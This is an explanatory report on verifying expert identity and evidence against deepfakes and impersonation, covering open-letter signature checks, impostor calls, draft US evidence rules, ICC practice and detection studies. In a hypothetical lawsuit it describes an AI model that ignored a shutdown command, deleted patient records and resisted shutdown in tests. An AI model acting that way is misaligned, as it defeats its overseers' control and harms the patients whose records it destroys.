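The software starts by treating all raters as fair. It then calculates everyone's goodness, uses those scores to recalculate fairness, and repeats both calculations until the scores stabilize. Raters who often disagree with the weighted opinion of others lose influence.

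Suppose a forger signs as Halloran. Two careful signers rate the entry −1, and three friends of the forger rate it +1. A simple average gives +0.2, so the entry looks genuine. If their earlier ratings have given the careful signers a fairness of 0.9 and the friends 0.2, the weighted score is (−0.9 − 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 5, or −0.24, and the entry looks fake. But if the friends first raised their fairness to 0.9 each by rating a few hundred real people accurately, the score would be +0.18.

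A crowd is probably good at removing jokes and bots. It also sorts signatures by how notable the signers are, so a fake Bill Gates signature would get plenty of scrutiny. A fake signature from an obscure specialist like Halloran is harder to catch. Strangers can check the profile against her real job and photograph, but a forger would have copied those from her university's website, so someone still has to ask her whether she agreed to sign.

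### Verified but anonymous

Some experts will speak only if their names are kept from the public. In early 2026 Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse too. *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (Axios, 27 February 2026) reported that the organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, verified signatures but let signers remain anonymous.

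Signers of the open letter supporting Anthropic had to show the organisers that they worked at Google or OpenAI, and could then choose whether to be named. When Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, about half were anonymous. By 10 March there were nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). The organisers promised to delete the verification data within 24 hours, and they have admitted two errors.

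Two known errors among nearly 900 signatures is a much better record than the pause letter's. Deleting the data prevents a hacker or a court order from exposing signers, but then neither the organisers nor an outside auditor can look for a third error. An employee could also sign again the next day unless the organisers kept some trace of the first signature. Keeping a hash of each work address would not be safe by itself, because an employer could hash every address in its staff directory and look for matches. The organisers would have to mix in a secret value before hashing, and then guard that value.

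The check itself can expose people to their employer, since a confirmation message sent to a Google address arrives on Google's own servers. The worry is reasonable at Google, which shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after staff protested against Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon contract, according to a source who spoke to Fortune (2026) in May. A Google DeepMind researcher would discuss the later dispute with the magazine only anonymously.

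People have lost their jobs for appearing on lists of signers. In 2004 a member of Venezuela's National Assembly published the names and identity numbers of people who had petitioned for a vote on removing President Hugo Chávez. According to IPTF, a privacy group within the blockchain project Ethereum, public-sector workers on the list were fired, and in 2018 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Venezuela responsible for such dismissals.

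IPTF proposes a petition with no list of signers. Each signer uses a credential from an outside issuer to produce a cryptographic proof of eligibility, which works only once per petition. An intermediary combines many of these proofs into one and posts it publicly. Anyone can then check how many eligible people signed, without learning who they were. This would suit a letter meant to show that 500 employees of a company agree, but it would be of little use for one that relies on Halloran's opinion, because readers give weight to her record and a count hides it.

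In the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, staff of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement relied on both the number of its signatories and the famous names among them. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. The nonprofits that helped organise the statement included Encode, whose general counsel had received the fake reporter's email about Tennessee in April.

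The programmer akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) saved a copy of the list on the first day. It has 1,134 signers, of whom 867 gave a name and 267, just under a quarter, appear only as "Anonymous" with an employer. On "We Will Not Be Divided", about half were anonymous. The difference makes sense, because Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the July statement, while people who signed the February letter were putting pressure on their own bosses.

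Readers can check many of the named signers without relying on the organisers. Anthropic announced that its chief executive, several co-founders and senior staff had signed. The list includes Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, who confirms on his long-running website that he signed because he agrees with the statement (O'Callahan, 2026, *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*). He adds that he knows some of the other signers and believes they are sincere. Readers have to take the organisers' word for the 267 anonymous entries, but a skeptical senator could ignore those and still have 867 named signers.

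Even a named entry may not show the name the signer gave. One OpenAI researcher appears as "Roon", a pseudonym well known on X. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes the researcher as saying "honestly I signed it as my real name" and explaining that the organisers thought the pseudonym was cooler. If that is right, the organisers knew who had signed and chose to publish the pseudonym instead.

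A confirmed signature also doesn't show how far someone agrees. Emad Mostaque, the head of the AI company Stability AI, did sign the 2023 pause letter, but then wrote that a six-month pause was probably not the best idea. The July organisers handled this better by publishing personal comments beside the names. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 76 comments at one count. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control* highlights Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. An aide who cited Sawyer as a supporter of slowing down would misunderstand his view, even though the signature is authentic.

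### Impostors on live calls

Someone on a live call has only seconds to check who is speaking, while organisers of a letter have days to check a name. On 19 September 2024 Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with a man he took to be Dmytro Kuleba, who had stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister two weeks earlier. The invitation had come by email under Kuleba's name. The caller looked and sounded as Kuleba had in earlier meetings, but began pressing Cardin for his views on the coming US election and on firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin found this out of character and ended the call. The State Department then confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba, and Senate security officials warned other offices.

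Cardin did well to notice the fraud, but he depended on the impostor asking suspicious questions. If the questions had been more ordinary, he might not have noticed. His staff could have prevented the fraud by contacting Kuleba through the State Department or the Ukrainian embassy when the email arrived.

In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials, often to other officials. The next month someone imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the messaging app Signal, using a cloned voice and the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". The name looked like an official address, but Signal users can type anything as their display name. According to a State Department cable, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. In December the FBI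 reported that such impersonations were continuing.

These impostors posed as people from government, not as scientists. An AI expert who gets a call from someone claiming to be a senator's aide may be facing the same trick, and can respond the same way, by hanging up and calling the senator's office on its published number.

### Checks that survive a perfect fake

People once advised asking a suspicious caller to turn sideways or pass a hand in front of their face, because older face-swapping software often failed when the caller did so. This is a way of detecting fakes by eye, and it is losing its value as quickly as other detection methods. Microsoft's system already generates head and upper-body movement faster than ordinary video plays. Useful checks are those that would work even if the picture and voice were flawless.

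A separate-channel check passes that test if the second channel really is separate. Anyone who has broken into Halloran's mailbox can answer a clerk's email as Halloran and imitate her old correspondence with the committee. A phone call to her office is safer. Suppose a forger has a one in 100 chance of controlling her email and the same chance of controlling her office telephone. If the two are independent, the chance of controlling both is one in 10,000. But if the clerk calls the mobile phone on which Halloran also reads her email, one stolen phone defeats both checks. Compromised accounts are a practical concern, because the impostors in the FBI's warning were trying to get into officials' accounts and could use the contacts they found there to choose their next targets.

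Unscripted questions work when they are about something the two people share. In July 2024 an executive at Ferrari received a call about a confidential deal from someone using the voice of the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. A technical question would be a weaker test. The editors at *Undark* caught a false writer because she did not know her own subject, but an impostor can now use a chatbot to supply answers during the call, and one with access to Halloran's papers will produce good answers to most questions about them. It won't have a record of what she and the committee's chair talked about over lunch. But a clerk who has never met her has no such memory to ask about, and an honest witness may have forgotten the lunch.

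An agreed passphrase gives two people who have never met a shared secret. The clerk calls Halloran on her known number the day before and gives her two words picked at random from a list of 2,000. That makes four million possible pairs, and an impostor on the next day's video call gets one guess. The passphrase fails if the clerk emails it to a mailbox that a forger is reading, or if the committee uses it again after Halloran has said it on a recorded line. It also can't establish who she is. If the clerk takes the phone number from a forged letter, the clerk will be giving the passphrase to the impostor.

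Testifying in person rules out synthetic video during the session. A committee that watches Halloran walk in, and compares her with her passport and a colleague's recollection of her, does not need to judge how convincing deepfakes have become. It could still miss that a witness has given a false employment history, or that a professor is reading out a statement written by a lobbyist. Someone could also alter the recording afterwards.

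### The costs of checking

Checking one witness by phone takes little time, but a committee with 1,000 written submissions would need about 167 hours to spend ten minutes on each, or roughly four weeks of one clerk's time. Checking only the 40 it meant to quote would take less than seven hours, which is manageable. However, a forged submission that nobody quotes might still influence a staff member who reads it, or add to a count of letters for and against a bill.

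Checks also burden some witnesses more than others. A professor at a well-known American university has an office number, a staff page and colleagues whom a clerk can find in minutes. An independent researcher in Nairobi may have only a free email address and a mobile phone, and may be asleep when the clerk calls. Requiring witnesses to appear in person would be worse, since the researcher would need a visa and a plane ticket to give five minutes of evidence. An institution worried about deepfakes could end up hearing mostly from people who live nearby or whom it already knows, which is one of the main objections from those who prioritize open participation.

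Some of this is avoidable. A clerk can arrange a call at a sensible hour, or ask a local university or a co-author with a known address to vouch for the researcher. Whoever vouches needs to have dealt with the researcher directly, because someone who has only exchanged emails could be as mistaken as the scientists who thought they were writing to Caroline Williams.

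## The case for ordinary tests of evidence and open participation

The researcher in Nairobi would have an easier time with a committee that read the submission first and asked for proof of identity only if something looked wrong. People who favor this approach point out that letters and signatures were being forged centuries before anyone could clone a voice. Courts and editors learned to ask questions that also work on a synthetic video: where the material came from, who can vouch for it, whether anything independent supports it, and who gains if people believe it.

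Several of the known fakes failed ordinary tests like these. Web searches found no Michael Chen at Acutus, and editors at *Undark* exposed a fake writer by asking her about her pitch. No rule about AI would have stopped whoever put Xi Jinping's name on the pause letter, because that took only a web form.

New authentication rules also burden honest people, such as an engineer who leaks a video or a researcher whose phone number no committee has on file, while a careful forger can get around watermarks and provenance records. If the rules work this way in practice, they will distinguish insiders from outsiders more reliably than genuine statements from fakes.

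### Are the fears overblown?

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study news and misinformation, argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that fears about generative AI were overblown. AI would make false content cheaper to produce, but there was already more of it than most people wanted, and a small minority of people read most of it. AI would make fakes more convincing, but forgers could already make convincing pictures with ordinary editing software. It could also tailor messages to each reader, but the evidence that this makes them much more persuasive was weak, and they would still have to reach those readers.

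Masnick made a similar argument on the technology site Techdirt in August 2026, writing that the EU's AI Act is "aimed at a threat that never really materialized". That claim is hard to reconcile with the steep rise in AI fakes that Full Fact has recorded. The skeptics' view of harm has better support, since Full Fact's researchers saw little or no potential for specific harm in more than half of the examples they rated.

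The argument about appetite assumes that people choose what to read, so it doesn't apply to a committee, whose clerk has to open whatever arrives. A forger who wants to mislead one subcommittee needs only one reader. Simon and colleagues therefore give legislators a reason to be cautious about regulating the chatbots the public uses, but they give a clerk little reason to skip a phone call. Their point about quality applies better to committees, because anyone with a typewriter could have forged a letter from a professor. AI has mainly made it easier to forge the professor's voice and face.

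### Judging the argument instead of the speaker

Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, might be expected to want strict rules because he has been a target of fake videos. In *I'm watching myself on YouTube saying things I would never say*, Varoufakis (2026) recalls a colleague congratulating him on a video talk that he couldn't remember giving. A couple of minutes into watching it, he realised it was fake, because it showed him in his Athens office wearing a blue shirt that had never left his island house. Hundreds more fakes followed. He filled in complaint forms, and some of the videos came down a week or more later, but they reappeared at once under other names, and within days he had given up.

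He then suggested, more hopefully, that viewers who can't tell who is speaking in a video might have to judge what the speaker says. He links this to *isegoria*, a principle of Athenian democracy, which he defines as the right to have your views judged on their merits, whoever you are and however well you express them. Historians usually define it as each citizen's equal right to address the assembly, but his suggestion doesn't depend on which definition is right.

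Judging testimony by its content rather than its source works for some of what experts tell committees. When Paul Ohm warned senators not to wait for a full system of AI governance, they could weigh his reasons without knowing who he was. But Ruth Halloran's sentence "We found no evidence that the model resisted shutdown" gives no reasons. It reports what happened in her laboratory, so its value depends on whether she ran the tests, ran them well and described them honestly. Without her name it is worth almost nothing, since anyone could have typed it. Goldman pointed out that even when an expert does give reasons, a novice often can't check them.

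An anonymous author can partly solve this problem by supplying something others can test, such as code or logs. Another scientist can then repeat the experiment and tell the committee what happened. But the committee is then relying on the second scientist's reputation, so it still has to know who is speaking.

Varoufakis's own experience counts against his hope, too. He found no fault with what his double was saying and recognized the fake only by the shirt. Some viewers thought the fakes were more articulate than he is, which suggests that a good forgery could win a contest of arguments. His opponents circulated the fakes as proof of his idiocy, so they were still judging him rather than the arguments.

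Varoufakis himself calls the hope insufficient, because technology companies own the servers and feeds and can certify their own speech as authentic while burying everyone else's. He proposes putting what he calls cloud capital under social ownership, which a committee clerk cannot arrange. But his worry still applies on a smaller scale. A committee that trusted only signed files would favor AI companies, which can easily run a signing system, over their critics.

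### Anonymous and assisted participation

Privacy and free-speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation defend the right to speak anonymously. American advocates often cite the case of Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The US Supreme Court ruled for her in 1995. If speakers must give their names, people who would criticise an employer or a government may stay silent, and the public then loses true statements as well as false ones.

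The right to speak anonymously doesn't oblige a committee to treat an anonymous author as an expert. A committee can read an unsigned submission and check its documents without giving it the weight it would give Halloran's word. If the author's job matters, staff can confirm it privately, as the organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" did for employees of Google and OpenAI. The free-speech case is therefore strongest against rules that would reject unsigned evidence outright, and much weaker against asking a scientist to confirm that a submission made in their name is theirs.

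In the same Techdirt post, Masnick also argues that marking will most burden the people who benefit most from AI tools. In a hearing, these could include scientists who write in a second language or need a synthetic voice. A committee can ask them whether the words express their own views.

Fear of fakes can also become a reason to close proceedings. According to Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras*, the policy-making body of the US federal courts cited deepfakes when it opposed two bipartisan bills to bring cameras into courtrooms. Footage does give forgers material, but without official video, someone who sees a suspicious clip of a trial can compare it only with the transcript.

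### The ordinary threshold in US courts

US federal courts are a good test of whether existing evidence rules can handle AI, because their rule-makers have spent three years considering whether it requires new ones. Capra (2024), a Fordham law professor who drafts proposals for the courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, quotes the current standard. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the party offering an item, called the *proponent*, has to back up its description of the item with evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the description is right.

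The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the item authentic, which is a low bar. A witness who recognises the people in a video is normally enough. The jury then sees the video, and the opposing party can argue that it is fake. The low bar helps people who can't afford a forensic expert, such as a tenant who filmed a flooded kitchen on a phone.

In a May report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) set out a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) for disputes about deepfakes. It has two steps:

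1. An opponent who claims that generative AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part, must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did.
2. If the opponent succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury never sees it.

Suppose a judge thinks a recording is only 40% likely to be real, but accepts that a reasonable jury could disagree. Under the present rule, the jury would hear it. If the dispute reached the second step of the draft, the judge would exclude it.

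The opponent would normally have to give notice before trial. The draft also covers items such as newspapers, which courts usually accept without a witness. It doesn't cover forgeries made without AI, which would stay under the old standard. James Dever, the judge who chairs the committee's parent body, asked why a new burden should apply only to AI fakes. Capra replied that AI fakes are easier to make and harder to detect than traditional forgeries, and that a broader rule would unsettle areas of law such as the authentication of social media posts.

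### When a party calls an expert's recording fake

Imagine a hospital sues an AI company because its model ignored a shutdown command and deleted patient records. The hospital offers a recording of a meeting in which Halloran seems to tell the company's engineers that the model resisted shutdown in one test in five. To show that the company had a warning, the hospital has to prove that Halloran said this, but not that her figure was right. One of her colleagues testifies that the voice is hers. The company calls the recording a deepfake.

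| What each side shows | Present rule | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| The company says only that anyone can clone a voice. | The jury hears the recording. | The same, because the company has not met the first step. |
| The company shows that the file dates from two weeks after the meeting, and Halloran swears that she never said the words. | The jury normally still hears the recording, along with the company's evidence. | The company has probably met the first step, so the hospital must now persuade the judge. |
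| The hospital replies only with the colleague who knows her voice. | The colleague's testimony is normally enough. | The judge would probably exclude the recording, since a good clone could fool the colleague. |
| The hospital instead produces the phone that made the recording, with the original file on it, and an engineer's notes of the warning. | The jury hears the recording. | The judge would probably admit it, and the company could still tell the jury that it is fake. |

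People on the committee disagreed about how hard the first step would be. Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs it, thought it might be fairly easy, because a defendant could swear that the person in the video was someone else. Capra answered that a judge would still have to find such a statement sufficient. Halloran's denial should count for more than a defendant's, as long as she doesn't work for the company or have some other stake in the case.

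Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department raised the opposite problem, asking how an opponent could ever produce evidence of a deepfake if the best ones are undetectable. Capra pointed to signs outside the picture and sound, such as the device the file came from. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a longer list that Capra proposed in September, which includes inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the file, and independent evidence that contradicts the recording. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight items concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording. These are ordinary tests of evidence, which supports the skeptics, but they also favor whoever holds the records, which in this example is probably the company.

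### Rule 707 and evidence that AI openly produced

The committee has also drafted a Rule 707, for evidence that a party acknowledges is the output of AI. An expert witness who uses AI to reach a conclusion already has to show under Rule 702 that the methods are reliable. A party might avoid that test by calling a technician who ran a facial recognition system but doesn't know how it works. Rule 707 would apply the same standards to the output itself. Under the committee's May 2026 revision, the proponent would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, though in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

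Rule 901(c) is therefore about whether an item is what it seems to be, and Rule 707 is about whether a machine's conclusion should be believed. One dispute could involve both. If the AI company wanted to show the jury a detector's score indicating that Halloran's recording is 93% likely to be synthetic, that score would itself be AI output, and the company would presumably need an expert to explain it. The judge could consider the score more freely when deciding whether to admit the recording, because most evidence rules don't bind judges on such preliminary questions.

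### Why the rule-makers are waiting

Neither rule is in force. The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 and received 59 written responses by the deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. In May 2026 the committee put off both drafts until its autumn meeting. The agenda for the May meeting described Rule 901(c) as ["prepared, but not approved"](), and it was still a working draft in September.

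The main reason for waiting was a shortage of cases. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial judges in January, and 931 (45%) replied. Only 15 had encountered a claim that evidence was a deepfake. Members of the committee added that judges have long experience with forgeries and that offering fake evidence is already a crime. The Justice Department argued that a special rule might encourage parties to make unfounded deepfake claims, which would delay trials and force prosecutors to hire experts routinely. It also warned that the technology could be very different in two years.

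The survey counts challenges, so it can't show how many fakes went unnoticed. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. The government later dropped the case, and the informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material. The committee learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey.

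A housing dispute in California state court, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, offers evidence for both sides. *Deepfakes Are Entering U.S. Courtrooms* reports that Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed something wrong with a video of a witness. The witness was a real person, but the video appeared to be a deepfake, and Kolakowski dismissed the case. An attentive judge caught it without a new rule, but a better fake might have got through, and the low threshold would have done little to stop it.

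Rebecca Delfino, a law professor who wants judges instead of juries to decide whether evidence is authentic, rejects the comparison with older forgeries. "That doesn't cut it," she said in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. Furman gave the committee more specific reasons: deepfakes are easy to make, hard to detect and unusually powerful when a jury sees or hears them. He also warned that rule-making is slow. Even if the committee had published Rule 901(c) in the summer of 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028.

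On 15 October the committee heard from a panel of specialists in Boston. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said that AI images keep improving and that she doesn't believe there will be a scientific method for detecting them. She added that each company has its own watermark, so there is no universal way to check content. Devin Norder, a product manager at Meta, said that people cannot tell recent models' output from authentic media, and that such output takes little time or money to make. Brinsa, who reports these remarks, notes that both have worked on provenance records, so they know the subject well. Their companies also have an interest in courts relying on the records they help design.

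Anderson's forecast may be too gloomy, at least for the near future. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested five detection methods on 200 AI images and 200 real photographs. When a flag from any one method was enough to label an image fake, 28% of the real photographs were mislabeled. Requiring two methods to agree cut this to 2%, while still catching 91.5% of the AI images. But the real photographs were at least 12 years old and the AI images were new, which may have made them easier to tell apart. The test also included no voices or video.

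The panel does not seem to have hurried the rule-makers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. They have a reasonable case for waiting, since judges can already exclude some fakes and a badly drafted rule would be hard to undo. But the draft would fix a real weakness in the current rules, which can let a fake recording reach a jury just because a witness sincerely mistakes a cloned voice for the real one.

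### What a mere allegation should achieve

A claim that a genuine recording is fake can do as much damage as a fake. Mitchell, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, notes that such claims force the other side to spend money proving that its evidence is real. US judges already have some ways to resist them. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing linked the demonstration to the case. Two years later a court in New York overturned a judgment after the defendant's lawyer had claimed, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". But another court let defence lawyers question an agent about possible AI manipulation of a video, even though they could offer nothing to support the idea.

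Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, examines the same problem at the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. Dashti uses the term *synthetic doubt* for an objection that a digital item may be AI-generated or AI-altered. The objection takes one sentence to make, but answering it may require original files, platform records and expert witnesses. Dashti proposes three stages:

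1. The party offering the item explains where it came from, how someone collected and preserved it, and why it is reliable enough for its purpose. A decisive recording needs a fuller account than a background photograph.
2. The objector gives a concrete reason to doubt this particular item, such as a missing original, conflicting versions or a detector's alert about a specific segment. "Videos can be deepfaked" is not enough.
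3. The judges choose a response in proportion to the doubt. They might order the release of the original file, hear an expert, give the item less weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

A mere allegation would therefore not trigger special review, though the objector could still argue that the item deserves little weight. The lack of a provenance record would not normally count against the item either. This matters for evidence the ICC receives, such as the social media videos of alleged executions that supported its 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli.

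The obvious objection is that the ICC's founding treaty forbids placing any burden of proof or rebuttal on the accused. Dashti replies that giving a reason is different from proving a fake, and compares it with the ICC's requirement that defendants give notice of an alibi. This reply works only if the threshold stays low, because a defendant who needed an expert's report before the judges would listen would in effect be carrying a burden. Dashti therefore wants judges to consider ordering the other side to release the original file, if it controls that file, before they reject an objection as too vague.

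An objector has to show less at this second stage than under the US draft, which requires enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The judges can also make their response stronger or weaker. No ICC chamber has decided a full objection of this kind, so nobody knows whether the approach would save time or just shift the argument to what counts as a concrete reason.

### What carries over to hearings

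The rule against bare allegations also works well for committees. In the example of the invented laboratory, the chief scientist is recorded admitting that the company skipped a safety test. If the company says only that voice clones exist, it gives a committee no new reason to doubt the recording. The chair can ask what exactly is wrong with the recording and reasonably expect a specific answer, because the company can check its own calendars and call logs.

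Halloran would be in a weaker position if a fake clip of her appeared, because she would have no original to produce and couldn't easily prove that a conversation never happened. A committee that demanded the proof required by the US draft might dismiss a truthful denial. Dashti's lower threshold would suit Halloran better. If she said that she was teaching that afternoon and had never tested the model in question, the committee would have a concrete reason to ask whoever supplied the clip where it came from.

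Committees can also borrow the courts' range of responses to doubtful evidence. A court must decide whether the jury may see an item, but a committee can keep a recording on file, call it unconfirmed and decline to quote it. It can also look for corroboration. Ali notes that Scottish criminal law requires a second, independent source for crucial facts. Two newspaper articles about the same leaked clip would not meet that standard, since both depend on one file.

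The draft rule's protection for juries doesn't carry over to committees. A judge can rule on a recording before the jury hears it, but committee members do both jobs, and they may have watched the clip online before anyone questioned it. Penalties are also weaker. A lawyer who knowingly offers fake evidence risks prosecution and losing their career, whereas someone who emails a forged letter from a free account may never be identified.

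The biggest gap is that a committee has no opposing party to challenge the evidence. Both the US draft and Dashti's framework rely on someone to object, which the other side in a trial has good reason to do. When a committee receives 1,000 written submissions, its staff have to raise the doubts themselves.

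## Whether faked experts are believed, and whether labels help

Staff can raise doubts about testimony only if they notice something wrong with it. If they can spot fakes unaided, committees can rely on ordinary judgment, as the skeptics suggest. If they can't, but a label reliably cancels a fake's effect, the case for marking synthetic media is stronger. If neither works, committees have more reason to sign their recordings and telephone their witnesses. The relevant experiments mostly used strangers, politicians or photographs of objects. None showed a legislator a faked AI scientist, so applying the results to hearings takes some guesswork.

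### Telling a clone from a real voice

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to make a 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden. They split 604 listeners into two groups. The first group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener judged them to be the same person in 83% of pairs. Listeners were good at telling real people apart, and the typical listener mistook two people with similar voices for one in only 11% of pairs.

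The second group heard one clip at a time and had to say whether it was real or AI-generated. They recognised 61% of the clones, but they also called a third of the genuine voices fake. They were more accurate with longer clips and with unscripted speech. The average clip lasted about five seconds, so a committee that listens to a witness for an hour has an advantage over these volunteers. A faked opening statement would be harder to detect than faked answers to questions, because genuine witnesses often read their opening statements too.

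Listeners did worse in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). Fifty people in the UK heard 40 human voices and 40 clones, and judged 62% of the human voices and 58% of the clones to be human. The difference could be due to chance. Another 50 listeners judged the two kinds to be human at almost the same rate, 72% and 70%. Synthetic voices that didn't copy a specific person were much easier to recognise as synthetic. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from every recording, which may have taken away useful clues. But they ran the experiments in October 2024, and cloning has improved since then.

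Some of the clues people use to recognize synthetic voices are worthless. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short scam calls to 22 people, who identified only 37.5% of them correctly. With so few listeners, and only two synthetic and two human voices, the study can't show that people do worse than chance. Listeners often cited pauses and filler words as signs of a human speaker, but the scripts for both kinds of voice contained the same "ums". They gave many of their wrong answers with moderate to high confidence.

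All three studies used voices the listeners didn't know. An aide who has talked to Ruth Halloran for years might notice a fake of her voice. Senator Cardin ended his call with the fake Kuleba because of the caller's questions, not the voice.

### Spotting fake video and photographs

People do a little better with video, at least when the fakes are old. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 1,901 students 70 ten-second clips of people talking, half of them deepfakes from a collection published in 2020. The students judged 63% of the clips correctly, accepting three-quarters of the real ones but catching only half of the fakes.

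Newer generators produce video that is at least as hard to recognise. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 36 clips, half of them from recent generators such as Google's Veo 3, and averaged 60% accuracy. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used nine generators to continue real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies from its opening frame. Human reviewers recognised 69% of the fakes from open-source generators and 53% of those from closed-source ones, but only 41% of those from Seedance 2.0, a closed-source generator. These results don't give a detection rate for faked testimony at hearings. A witness at a desk moves less than a flood, so a generator has fewer chances to make visible errors, but people also look at faces more critically than at water.

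A June study of legal evidence comes closer to a committee's work, although it used photographs of objects. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 genuine pictures of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as photos of dented cars and spoiled food. Six image generators produced a synthetic counterpart to each one. The researchers showed ten real and ten synthetic pictures to each of 136 people without forensic training.

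These volunteers were right 64.8% of the time. On pictures from the two strongest generators, they caught 48.5% and 51% of the fakes, no better than guessing. They also mistook 36% of the genuine photographs for fakes, including half of the genuine receipts, often because creases and warped paper looked suspicious. Their quickest answers were the most accurate, at 72%, and their slowest the least, at 61%, probably because people spend longer on pictures they find hard to judge.

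The volunteers knew that some of the pictures were synthetic, and they had no case file or testimony to compare them with. A committee would usually have more context and be less suspicious. Still, both kinds of error matter equally for testimony. A committee that relied on its members' eyes and ears would accept good fakes and reject genuine evidence that looked odd, such as a video of Halloran shot on an old phone at the back of a lecture hall.

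### Detectors outside the laboratory

Software can detect fakes far better than people under the right conditions. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also tested still images of faces, and the better of their two detectors classified 97% correctly, while human viewers performed at chance. But on the talking videos, the better detector classified only 49% correctly. It caught 83% of the fakes only because it labeled most clips fake, including 86% of the real ones. The researchers had chosen detectors that were not trained on that collection of videos. A clerk checking a clip from an unknown source would also be relying on a detector that was not trained on videos from that source.

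Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector scores 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested open-source detectors on deepfakes that had circulated on social media. On average, their AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on academic test sets. A drop that large would leave a nearly perfect detector doing about as well as guessing.

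*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that commercial products did better on the same collection, though none reached 90% accuracy. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that the results were markedly below what vendors advertise. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) report that the best commercial detector scored 82%, while three open-source models scored between 61% and 69% even after further training. They then tuned one of the simple open methods more carefully and reached 81%. So part of the gap comes from poor tuning, and a parliament's research service might close it cheaply for a while.

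*Fit for Purpose?* (2025) concludes that detectors only a few years old appear largely obsolete against newer generators. Tests on the crisis footage suggest the same. Seven detectors with AUCs between 67.6% and 98.6% on public test sets averaged between 43.9% and 57.3% on the new clips. Liang and colleagues also simulated what happens to a video as people share it on social media. A group of AI models specially trained to detect fakes caught 46% of them before the simulated sharing and 1.4% afterwards. A committee that has to test a clip should therefore ask for the earliest copy it can get.

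Checking with a second detector may add little. Tan and colleagues gave their photographs to four general-purpose AI models from three companies. The models never labelled a real photograph as fake, but on average they missed more than half of the synthetic ones, and 94% of those from the hardest generator. If their errors had been independent, all four would have missed the same fake about 10% of the time, but they did so 39% of the time. Three specialised detectors did worse, and the best caught only 9% of the fakes.

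People and models made different mistakes, which is more promising. One synthetic picture showed burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes. All four models accepted it as real, and one praised the natural lighting. A volunteer rejected it because nobody would serve burnt toast with good tomatoes. Someone who knows Halloran's field could similarly catch a fake of her by noticing that it describes an experiment she would never run. For 15% of the pictures, however, most people and most models were both wrong.

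### What a flag is worth

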